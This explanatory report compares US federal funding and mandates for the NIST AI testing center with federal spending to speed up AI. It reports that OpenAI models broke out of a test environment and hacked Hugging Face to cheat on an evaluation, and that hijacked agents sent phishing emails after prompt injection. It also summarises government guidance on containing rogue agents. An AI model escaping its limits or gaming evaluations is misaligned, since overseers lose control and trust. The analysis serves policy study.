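# US government measures against AI loss of control compared with federal spending to speed AI up

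## What is being compared and how federal money is counted

Since 2023 the United States government has taken steps to guard against dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while also funding and otherwise promoting its faster development. Congress allocates $10 million a year to the federal center that tests new AI models for danger, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion, over 500 times the center's annual allocation, to the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up scientific research with AI (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026).

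The testing center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "The Center" refers to it under all three names.

The 500-to-1 ratio does not show how much more the government cares about speed than about safety, because the $10 million is a yearly figure and the $5 billion is a total across 278 projects. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, called the larger sum a pledge, while Stan called it a commitment. Neither word makes clear whether Congress has provided the money or an agency has signed a contract. Some of the Center's work also concerns dangers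 other than AI escaping human control. A fair comparison therefore needs a definition of the risk and a way of counting the dollars.

### Loss of control, misuse and ordinary faults

In this comparison, loss of control means AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot correct or stop. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for severe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting in which people had given them enough access to do damage. Bengio and colleagues concentrate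 on "active" scenarios, in which a system works around its overseers. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers passive scenarios, in which people gradually cede control to machines.

A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control more broadly, including any scenario in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". On one reading, a customer-service chatbot that ignores its script would qualify. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, compared this definition with several others and proposed sorting events by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.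 "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. The working definition above starts roughly where deviation ends, since people can still correct a deviation.

The nearest real case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). The models plainly acted against the intentions of the people running the test. Whether the case meets the second half of the definition depends on how long operators must be unable to stop a system before it counts as loss of control. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue, because it had been given a task and resorted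 to cheating to complete it. That is a good reason not to read rebellion into the episode, but a system can escape its operators' control while pursuing the goal they gave it. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Their judgment concerned scenarios with no clear way to regain control, so the break-in does not refute it, but AI systems now look closer to having those capabilities.

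Misuse is a person using AI to do harm. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing scam messages is misusing it, and the system does what its user wants. Misuse therefore calls for different remedies, such as screening users, refusing certain requests and prosecuting the fraudster. An ordinary product fault involves neither a malicious user nor a system that escapes correction. Bengio and colleagues list a chatbot that cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when no such fare existed. A fault like that can cost a customer money, but the company can fix it or switch the chatbot off.

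These boundaries determine which federal spending counts. Testing whether a model helps people build biological weapons addresses misuse, while testing whether it evades its monitors addresses loss of control. One federal office can run both kinds of test on the same budget line. A single incident can also involve both problems, for example when a criminal deliberately releases an AI agent that nobody can then shut down.

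### Caution measures and acceleration spending

A caution measure is a federal action whose stated aims include finding or reducing dangers from advanced AI, whether or not it costs money. The category covers the Center's budget, a presidential order that asks companies to submit models for testing, and a diplomatic meeting about AI risk. It is broader than loss of control because federal documents seldom separate that risk from misuse. Adding up caution measures therefore tends to overstate what the government has done about loss of control.

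Acceleration spending is federal money, credit or tax relief meant to make AI more capable, more available or more widely used. The Genesis Mission counts, as would a subsidized loan for a power plant that serves AI data centers. Permits and relaxed rules can also speed up AI, but they have no dollar amount to add to a total.

Some items belong on both sides of the comparison. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, sets out the agency's plan for a larger Center. The plan's stated purposes included accelerating AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, as well as testing commercial systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. An increase on those terms is both a caution measure and acceleration spending, so counting all of it on one side would skew the comparison.

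### The path of federal money

Federal money passes through five stages, and reporters cite dollar figures from each one, though the figures can differ widely. Suppose NIST wants $10 million in fiscal year 2028 for a new program to test whether operators can reliably shut down AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027.

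The first step is the President's request, the budget proposal that the White House sends to Congress for the following fiscal year. NIST must first persuade the Commerce Department to support the funding, and the department must then persuade the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office. Work on different years' budgets overlaps. In June 2026, according to Gates and Szakal's timeline, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending its fiscal 2026 money while Congress worked on fiscal 2027 and the administration prepared fiscal 2028. The Tax Policy Center's *How does the budget process work?* describes the President's budget as a proposal for spending levels, and Congress can provide more, less or nothing. In the example, the President requests the full $10 million in early 2027, but at that point NIST has received no money.

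An authorization is a law that permits a program and sets its terms. It may name a sum, often with the phrase "there is authorized to be appropriated". The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, explains that this wording leaves the funding itself to later laws. Some authorization acts instead provide money directly from the Treasury, an exception that matters for large sums, and CBO classes the result as mandatory spending. Most AI programs are not funded this way. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to put the Center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing such a bill would give the Center a firmer legal basis but would not provide any money.

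If Congress authorized the shutdown program at $10 million a year for five years, a headline about a $50 million safety program would be accurate, but the authorization alone would give NIST no money to spend.

An appropriation is a law that provides money an agency may commit, usually a set amount for a given fiscal year. It can also supply the legal authority for a program that no authorization law covers. Congress tends to appropriate lump sums to broad accounts and divide them up in the reports and explanatory statements that accompany the law. The fiscal 2026 statement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work ("no less than") and a maximum of $10 million for the Center ("up to").

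Congress often fails to finish its appropriations by October 1. It then passes a continuing resolution, a law that extends funding for weeks or months, typically at the previous year's level. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* notes that such a law sometimes covers the whole year. Fiscal 2027 began under a continuing resolution that funds agencies through December 11, 2026 at fiscal 2026 rates and, in Section 104, bars new programs unless Congress writes in an exception, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that at the end of November neither chamber had completed the year's twelve appropriations bills, and that Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting into February or March. A continuing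 resolution favors existing programs on either side of the comparison, and a flat budget may reflect Congress's failure to pass appropriations more than any decision about AI.

If Congress starts fiscal 2028 under similar terms, the shutdown program cannot begin in October 2027 because it is new. In this example, the appropriation becomes law in February 2028 and gives the program $8 million.

The agency can still move that money. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) defines reprogramming as shifting funds within one appropriations account to a purpose other than the one Congress intended. Agencies may generally do this unless a statute restricts it, though they often have to notify the appropriations committees first, for instance when they create or end a program or move more than a threshold amount. Shifting money between accounts is a transfer,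 which requires specific permission in law. Through reprogramming, an office can gain or lose funds without a new vote. In the example, NIST moves $1 million from the shutdown program to another project in the same account, leaving the program with $7 million.

An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract or an awarded grant. When Congress sets a deadline for obligating money, whatever the agency has not obligated by then expires. The shutdown program starts four months late and has to hire staff and choose contractors. By September 30, 2028, it has obligated $6 million, and the remaining $1 million expires.

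An outlay is the payment itself. Contractors bill as the work proceeds, so the Treasury pays out $2 million by the end of fiscal 2028 and the other $4 million over the next two years. Official documents have by now correctly listed the program at $50 million, $10 million, $8 million, $7 million, $6 million and $2 million.

A tax break needs no appropriation; it reduces the revenue the government collects. According to CBO, the budget records loans and loan guarantees at their estimated lifetime cost in present value, meaning what all the future payments are worth today. If the government lends $1 billion and expects repayments worth $950 million in today's money, the budget shows a cost of $50 million, even though the borrower has received $1 billion to build with. Announcements of defense contracts usually feature the contract ceiling, which is the most an agency may pay under the contract,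 and actual payments can fall far below it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Appropriations and the statements attached to them are the strongest evidence of how much money Congress was willing to give and for what declared purpose. They leave out measures that cost little, and they do not show whether an agency used the money well. Judging that requires the Center's own record, including its instructions, its agreements with companies and the tests it has run.

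Presidential orders show what the White House was prepared to ask of AI developers, but an order may go unenforced, and a later president can revoke it. Research programs at science and defense agencies can include work on understanding and controlling AI systems that a search of the budget for the word "safety" would miss. Most of the evidence on spending to speed AI up comes from defense contracts and infrastructure support. The main risk in counting that spending is adding contract ceilings, loans and yearly appropriations together as if they were the same thing.

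Talks with China cost almost nothing, so their absence from a budget table is weak evidence of how seriously officials take the risk. It matters more whether the two governments discussed AI risk and agreed on anything. Officials' own statements are the most direct evidence of what they believe about loss of control, but they are also the easiest to produce, and an official who wants more money or fewer rules has a reason to slant them.

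## What Congress gave the Center, 2024 to 2027

The Center has run on about $10 million a year since 2024. The Biden and Trump administrations each asked Congress for a large increase, but neither request had led to one by the end of November 2026. Published figures for the Center's budget range from $10 million to $300 million, and only the smallest refer to money that NIST could spend.

| Fiscal year | What the President asked for | What Congress provided | Stage reached |
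|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing for the Center, which did not yet exist | Permission to move up to $10 million from NIST's other research | Reprogramming |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, including the Center | No increase | Full-year continuing resolution |
| 2026 | A $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work | Up to $10 million for the Center, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | Appropriation |
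| 2027 | An increase for the Center, to $27 million or $28 million | Stopgap funding at the 2026 rate through December 11 | Request |

### Fiscal 2024: money from NIST's own laboratories

Congress gave the new AI Safety Institute no money of its own. Congress let NIST reprogram up to $10 million for the institute from its laboratory account, as Szakal explained in a June 2024 budget presentation.

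Congress had cut that account, NIST's laboratory funding, from $890.5 million in fiscal 2023 to $857.2 million. If NIST moved the full $10 million, it had $847.2 million left for everything else, 4.9% less than the year before. NIST also planned to hold 16 areas of work at their 2023 levels, including quantum science, cybersecurity and graphene research, so the remaining programs had to absorb both the cut and the cost of the Institute.

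The total for the same account rose from $953.0 million to $1,080.0 million. The growth came from community projects, which are local grants that members of Congress request by name. Funding for these rose from $62.5 million to $222.8 million, but NIST only passes that money through to the recipients. The same thing happened on a larger scale two years later, so NIST's totals are a poor guide to what the agency can spend on AI.

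The Institute had one other source of money in 2024, a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration manages to help agencies upgrade their technology. This was a one-time sum separate from NIST's appropriation, so it did not raise the base for later budgets. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a transfer of $4.3 million from the General Services Administration in fiscal 2025 for "IT modernization", which may have been an installment of the award, although the entry does not name the Institute. Counting both sources, the Institute had at most $20 million to start with.

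### Fiscal 2025: a large request and a flat budget

President Biden's fiscal 2025 budget requested $65 million for AI work across the Commerce Department. Szakal listed a $47.7 million increase for NIST to "invest in the United States AI Safety Institute" and to build on Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The Institute would have been a main beneficiary, but the increase would also have paid for technical guidance, testing infrastructure and help for organizations that wanted to measure AI risks.

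Congress provided none of the increase. It did not pass a regular Commerce bill for fiscal 2025 and funded the department through a full-year continuing resolution instead. The request for NIST's laboratories was $975.0 million. They received $857.2 million, the same as in 2024, according to the table that Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026.

Biden sent the request in March 2024, and the Presidency had changed hands by the time Congress settled the year's funding in March 2025. The continuing resolution held funding for NIST's laboratories flat as a group, so this was not a vote against the Institute. Work on AI safety fared no worse than the agency's other requests. But nobody in Congress secured an exception for the Institute, and such exceptions are common enough that a determined sponsor might have won one.

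NIST obligated $38.2 million of the $51.0 million appropriated for AI work across the agency in fiscal 2025, or about three-quarters, according to its budget submission. It expected to obligate $70.0 million on AI in fiscal 2026, $14.0 million more than that year's AI appropriation, which would require drawing on earlier balances. These figures cover all of NIST's AI programs and do not separate out the Center. They suggest that something besides the size of the appropriation, such as the pace of hiring or contracting, was holding back NIST's AI work in 2025.

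### Fiscal 2026: a minimum for NIST and a maximum for the Center

The Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million in fiscal 2026, and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. The appropriations bill passed the House 397–28 and the Senate 82–15, and the President signed it on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to fedbudgetguy's online record, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

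The explanatory statement attached to this law sets a minimum of $55 million for AI work across NIST, of which the Center may receive at most $10 million. The $55 million also covers AI work in NIST's laboratories that began long before the Center existed, including research on how to measure AI systems and on technical standards. Treating the $55 million as the Center's budget, an easy mistake, overstates that budget by a factor of at least five and a half.

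Because the $10 million is only a maximum, NIST can spend less than that on the Center. Congress protected NIST's general AI research from cuts but set no minimum for the Center. Summaries of the law tend to omit this difference. In an April 2026 letter asking House appropriators for more money, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and 25 other organizations correctly described how the law divides the money but called the $10 million "allocated" to the Center, as if it were a fixed sum. They did not propose an amount for the increase.

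NIST's fiscal 2027 request lists an existing base of $11 million for the Center, $1 million more than the explanatory statement. It also puts NIST's total fiscal 2026 appropriation for AI at $56 million, again $1 million above the statement's figure. The extra $1 million may be the same money in both cases, though NIST does not explain either difference. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with acceleration spending, and $10 million remains the better figure for what Congress intended the Center to receive.

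Congress gave NIST a total of $1.85 billion that year. Federal Budget IQ reported that the research account rose by $392 million over fiscal 2025. The entire increase went to community projects, which members of Congress had chosen for their districts and states. Gates and Szakal's table shows that these projects went from nothing to $405.3 million, while laboratory funding fell by $13.3 million. AI was one of the few areas where NIST's laboratories gained, with a rise from $51 million to $56 million.

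The money also moved slowly. In mid-June, with three and a half months left in the fiscal year, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan.

### Fiscal 2027: a request still waiting for a law

For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double the Center's budget. NIST's submission adds $16 million to the $11 million base, for "a total effort of $27 million". Gates and Szakal's slides describe the same request but show an increase of $17 million, to $28 million. The most likely explanation for the difference is an inflation adjustment. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. About $0.9 million of that is an automatic allowance for higher costs, and the other $16.1 million is for new activity. The slides seem to attribute both parts to the Center.

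The administration asked to cut NIST's total budget from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million, mostly by dropping community projects and ending a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers. It also proposed cutting quantum science by 32% and biotechnology by 35%, measured against what it would cost to continue them. The AI increase was the only program increase in NIST's budget, which suggests that the administration saw some value in the Center. But $16 million is a small sum, about one three-hundredth of the money that agencies committed to the Genesis Mission in July 2026.

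The stated purposes of the increase have little to do with loss of control. NIST assigned $11 million of it to rapid testing of American and foreign models for their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million was for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST's justification for the increase does not mention AI systems that evade oversight or resist correction. Testing for vulnerabilities could uncover such behavior, and a larger staff could study it, but Congress could approve the full request without deciding to spend anything on loss of control in particular.

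About $5.1 million of the increase would go to pay and benefits for 34 new positions. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment, computing and other services. NIST projected that the Center would publish eight test reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 with the increase and four without it.

Congress has not yet acted on the request. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the bill on May 13, 2026, by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the request. That difference is small enough that the House total could cover the whole increase for the Center, but the increase is not guaranteed. Gates and Szakal's table gives the House figure for the laboratories as a group, and the committee could divide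 that sum differently from the way the President proposed.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republicans, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no amount for the Center. That total is hard to compare with the House's, which is $1.30 billion with community projects and $1.03 billion without them. The committee supports AI research at NIST "to enhance American competitiveness", according to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

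Neither version had become law when the Senate text appeared. In mid-November the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the funding levels as still under negotiation after the midterm elections. The Center is operating under the continuing resolution. If Congress extends it for the full year without an exception, the Center's share of the appropriation will have stayed at roughly $10 million for four budgets, under two Presidents and through two name changes.

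### The proposals to authorize more

The largest dollar figures associated with the Center come from bills that would authorize spending without providing the money. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. It would authorize $100 million for the Center in each of fiscal years 2027, 2028 and 2029 (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that the measure "would give the center a $300 million budget" over those years. The total is right, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

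Even if Congress enacted the draft, the appropriations committees would still have to find the money. They fund the Center in the same bill as the Federal Bureau of Investigation, NASA and the National Science Foundation, so every increase competes with those agencies for a share of a fixed total. The Senate's version for fiscal 2027 is worth $81.1 billion. Raising the Center's funding from $10 million to $100 million would take about 0.1% of that, which is affordable, but the committees could legally keep providing $10 million a year.

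The draft would let the Center's director charge fees to large AI developers and to the private auditors the Center would license, and spend the proceeds "without further appropriation". The fees could not exceed the Center's costs, and the director would first have to set them through a formal rulemaking. The Center has depended on annual appropriations, so a steady income from the companies it examines would be a bigger change than the $100 million. It could also leave the Center financially dependent on those companies.

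The draft would greatly expand the Center's work. It lists 27 duties, including licensing the auditors, studying ways to label AI-generated content, advising on fraud detection and drawing up a list of occupations for AI training. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, is on the list too and bears directly on loss of control. The $100 million would also have to cover the Center's part in the draft's transparency and auditing rules for developers. The Center's budget would be ten times its present size, but some of the increase would go to new work, and one cannot tell from the draft how much would go to loss of control. The section would expire three years after enactment.

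On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to approve a different, smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte had introduced a week earlier. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, Roll Call reported, for a total of $120 million. Obernolte thought $20 million was too little and proposed raising it to $100 million a year, but he withdrew the amendment and left the amount for later negotiation.

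The committee was more willing to give the Center work than money. According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, members agreed by voice vote to have the Center develop standards for AI agents, include research on interpretability, and assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. These additions are more closely related to loss of control than anything in the President's request. The $100 million amendment was withdrawn, as was another that would have let the Center hire as many technical experts as it needed. As approved in committee, the bill would have authorized $20 million for the Center, less than the $27 million the President requested for fiscal 2027.

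An authorization would still help the Center. The Commerce Department can abolish an office that it created on its own, and a statute would make that harder. The statute would also give the Center's supporters a figure to cite when they ask appropriators for money.

### The British comparison

The one-eighth ratio that ABC News reported implies that the Center's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has a budget of about $80 million a year.

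The American economy is much the larger of the two, which makes the gap wider relative to what each country can afford. Taking annual output as roughly $31 trillion for the United States and $4 trillion for the United Kingdom, the calculation is:

- United States: $10 million ÷ $31 trillion = about $0.32 for every $1 million of output
- United Kingdom: $80 million ÷ $4 trillion = $20 for every $1 million of output
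- Ratio: $20 ÷ $0.32 = about 62

As a share of its economy, Britain therefore spends about 60 times as much on its institute as the United States spends on the Center. To match that share, the United States would have to give the Center about $620 million a year.

This comparison is flawed because testing an AI model costs about the same whatever the size of the country, and a country with an economy eight times larger does not need eight times as many evaluations of the same model. The plain eightfold gap is therefore the better measure of what each body can do, while the sixtyfold gap better reflects how much of its means each government has been willing to commit. Both gaps are striking, given that the leading American companies build most of the models that both bodies would want to test.

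The Center is only one part of NIST's AI work, and other federal agencies test models too. Even on a generous count that includes all $56 million of NIST's AI money, much of which pays for general research and standards, Britain would still be spending about 1.4 times as much in dollars and 11 times as much relative to its economy. Including other agencies' work could narrow the gap further, but a fair comparison would then also have to include British spending outside its institute.

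The proposals now before Congress would leave the United States spending less than Britain relative to the size of its economy. With the $27 million in the President's request, the Center would have about a third of its British counterpart's budget, and Britain would be spending about 23 times as much relative to its economy. If Congress appropriated the full $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft, the Center would have more money than its British counterpart for the first time, but the United States would be spending about one-sixth as much as Britain relative to its economy.

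## What the Center was told to do and what it did

The Center can test AI models but cannot require companies to provide them. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Since then it has had three names, a rewritten list of duties and several directors in quick succession.

### The founding mandate

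In the Commerce Department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), officials asked the new Institute to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide testing environments where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks" and work with similar institutes in allied countries, including the one Britain was setting up. According to Xavier's *US To Establish AI Safety Institute*, it would also write guidelines for evaluating and mitigating "dangerous capabilities" and run its own tests, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

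None of these tasks explicitly includes AI systems escaping human control, although "emerging AI risks" and "dangerous capabilities" are broad enough to cover it. The department created the Institute to help carry out its duties under Executive Order 14110, and the order's definition of the powerful models it covered included models that could evade human control or oversight through deception. Staff who wanted to study loss of control could therefore cite the order, but nobody had assigned them the subject.

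Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the Institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Within a year the Commerce Department had staffed the Institute and assembled a consortium of about 280 members to advise on AI safety.

NIST is not a regulator, and the Institute had no more power over companies than NIST did. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News compared AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The Center can examine any model already on the market, but it can examine an unreleased one only if the developer agrees. It cannot set a pass mark or block the release of a model that does badly.

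### The 2024 agreements and a joint test with Britain

In August 2024 the Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks.

The first published result came in November 2024, when the Institute and its British counterpart reported on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to do software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up.

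In the American cyber test, the model solved 13 of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. In the test of AI development, it had to make other machine-learning models better or faster. On a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most that human experts had achieved, it averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and in most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

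Most of this concerned misuse. Only the AI-development test came close to addressing loss of control, because AI that can improve other AI systems could make progress harder for people to supervise. The testers did not report on whether the model would deceive its overseers or resist shutdown. The exercise showed that a government body could test a leading company's model before release and publish unflattering results, with the company's consent. The two institutes did the same with OpenAI's o1 in December.

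### The June 2025 renaming

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the Institute's standards had been voluntary.

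The list of duties beneath Lutnick's remarks is a better guide to what changed.

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of AI models | Security of AI systems, plus help with voluntary industry standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| Testing models | The most advanced models and emerging risks | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept but narrowed |
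| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Nothing | Dropped |
| Outside researchers | Test environments for their use | Nothing equivalent | Dropped |
| Agreements with companies | Not listed | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | New on the list, though the practice began in 2024 |
| Foreign AI | Not listed | Evaluation of adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors, and of the international competition | New |
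| Other governments | Joint work with allied institutes | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation and US dominance of international standards | Replaced |
| Other federal agencies | Coordination in general terms | Joint evaluations with named defense, energy, security and intelligence bodies | Kept, more specific |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

Commentators disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed it as the continuation of the Institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion article listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk toward speed and global competitiveness.

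The table partly supports each of them. Pre-release testing, which most distinguished the Institute from the rest of NIST, survived, and the new list strengthened the basis for the agreements with companies. The international role changed the most. The founders wanted the Institute to align its work with allied institutes, while Lutnick's department wanted it to protect American companies from foreign rules.

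For loss of control, the word "demonstrable" matters more than the missing word "safety". The department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks. In June 2025 the Center could show that a model helped with a cyberattack by running the attack in a test, but most evidence that a model might escape its operators' control came from artificial experiments, which an unsympathetic official could call speculative. The words "such as" still left the Center's staff free to study other risks, including loss of control. But on his first day back in office, Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the text connecting the Center to the evasion of human control.

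The Center's duty to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems is relevant to loss of control. A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a trigger sets off hidden behavior, and the methods for finding one overlap with those for finding a model that conceals its aims without having been built to. But the Center's instructions apply the search only to adversaries' AI.

Later statements of the Center's priorities did not add loss of control either. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping international conditions in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The Center took its third name that autumn, after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The list of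 duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI". The department kept the same examples of "demonstrable risks", although the phrase could easily have covered loss of control and OpenAI had by then disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

The most detailed results the Center published under its second name are about Chinese systems. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model completed over 20% more of the software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

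The gaps in security were much larger. The Center tested whether outsiders could hijack an AI agent by planting malicious instructions in the material it was working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulated environments, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

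These findings about misuse and security are useful, but they don't show loss of control, because a hijacked agent is still obeying a person, the one who hijacked it. The comparison came from a department that wanted the world to adopt American AI. That is a reason to look closely at its choice of benchmarks, but not to dismiss a difference as large as 94% against 8%.

The Center evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, and then GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This probably explains much of the emphasis on China. The Center needs no permission to test a downloadable model or publish its findings, while its access to unreleased American models depends on the developers' goodwill. As a result, the public has learned more from the Center about models that trail the leading ones than about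 the leading models themselves.

### More laboratories and standards for agents

In 2026 the Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directions. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, it now had voluntary agreements with five of the main American developers.

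According to NIST's AI news, the Center also signed an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and another with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. The second agreement could give the Center some indirect influence, because companies that want federal customers have a reason to do well in its tests.

AI agents became a separate line of work in January 2026, when NIST (2026) asked developers, users and security researchers how to secure them, including how to limit and monitor what a deployed agent can access. The Center then started a standards initiative meant to let agents work securely for their users and connect with one another. The main aim of both was to make agents trustworthy enough for businesses to adopt, but limiting an agent's access is useful whether the danger comes from a hacker or from the agent itself.

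In October the Center came much closer to addressing loss of control when it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on its task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. Actions are "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. The definition therefore excludes agents that obey planted instructions, as the DeepSeek agents did in the 2025 tests.

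The July break-in appears to fit the agencies' definition of a control incident, since nobody told OpenAI's models to leave the test environment or attack another company. The definition is broader than loss of control as this comparison uses the term, because it includes incidents that operators can quickly correct. The agencies also defined a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

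Much of the advice assumes that an agent may work against its restrictions. NIST, NSA and CISA told companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to block the routes an agent could use to copy its own model's weights or run itself unmonitored. Companies should limit communication between agents so that they cannot coordinate without permission, and should have ways to stop an agent quickly. They should check that their monitoring works, preserve evidence after an incident, and strengthen containment before restarting the agent. The advice also covers warning anyone affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

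*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), a trade press article, uses the blunter word "rogue." Companies can ignore all ten practices, including the one on telling the government. Still, the practices are the clearest evidence that the Center has worked on loss of control, and they appeared without any change to its formal duties.

NIST's cybersecurity staff, working on a related problem, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". Its proposals for future work include updating NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents and creating new resources for model developers.

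### How much of the work concerns loss of control

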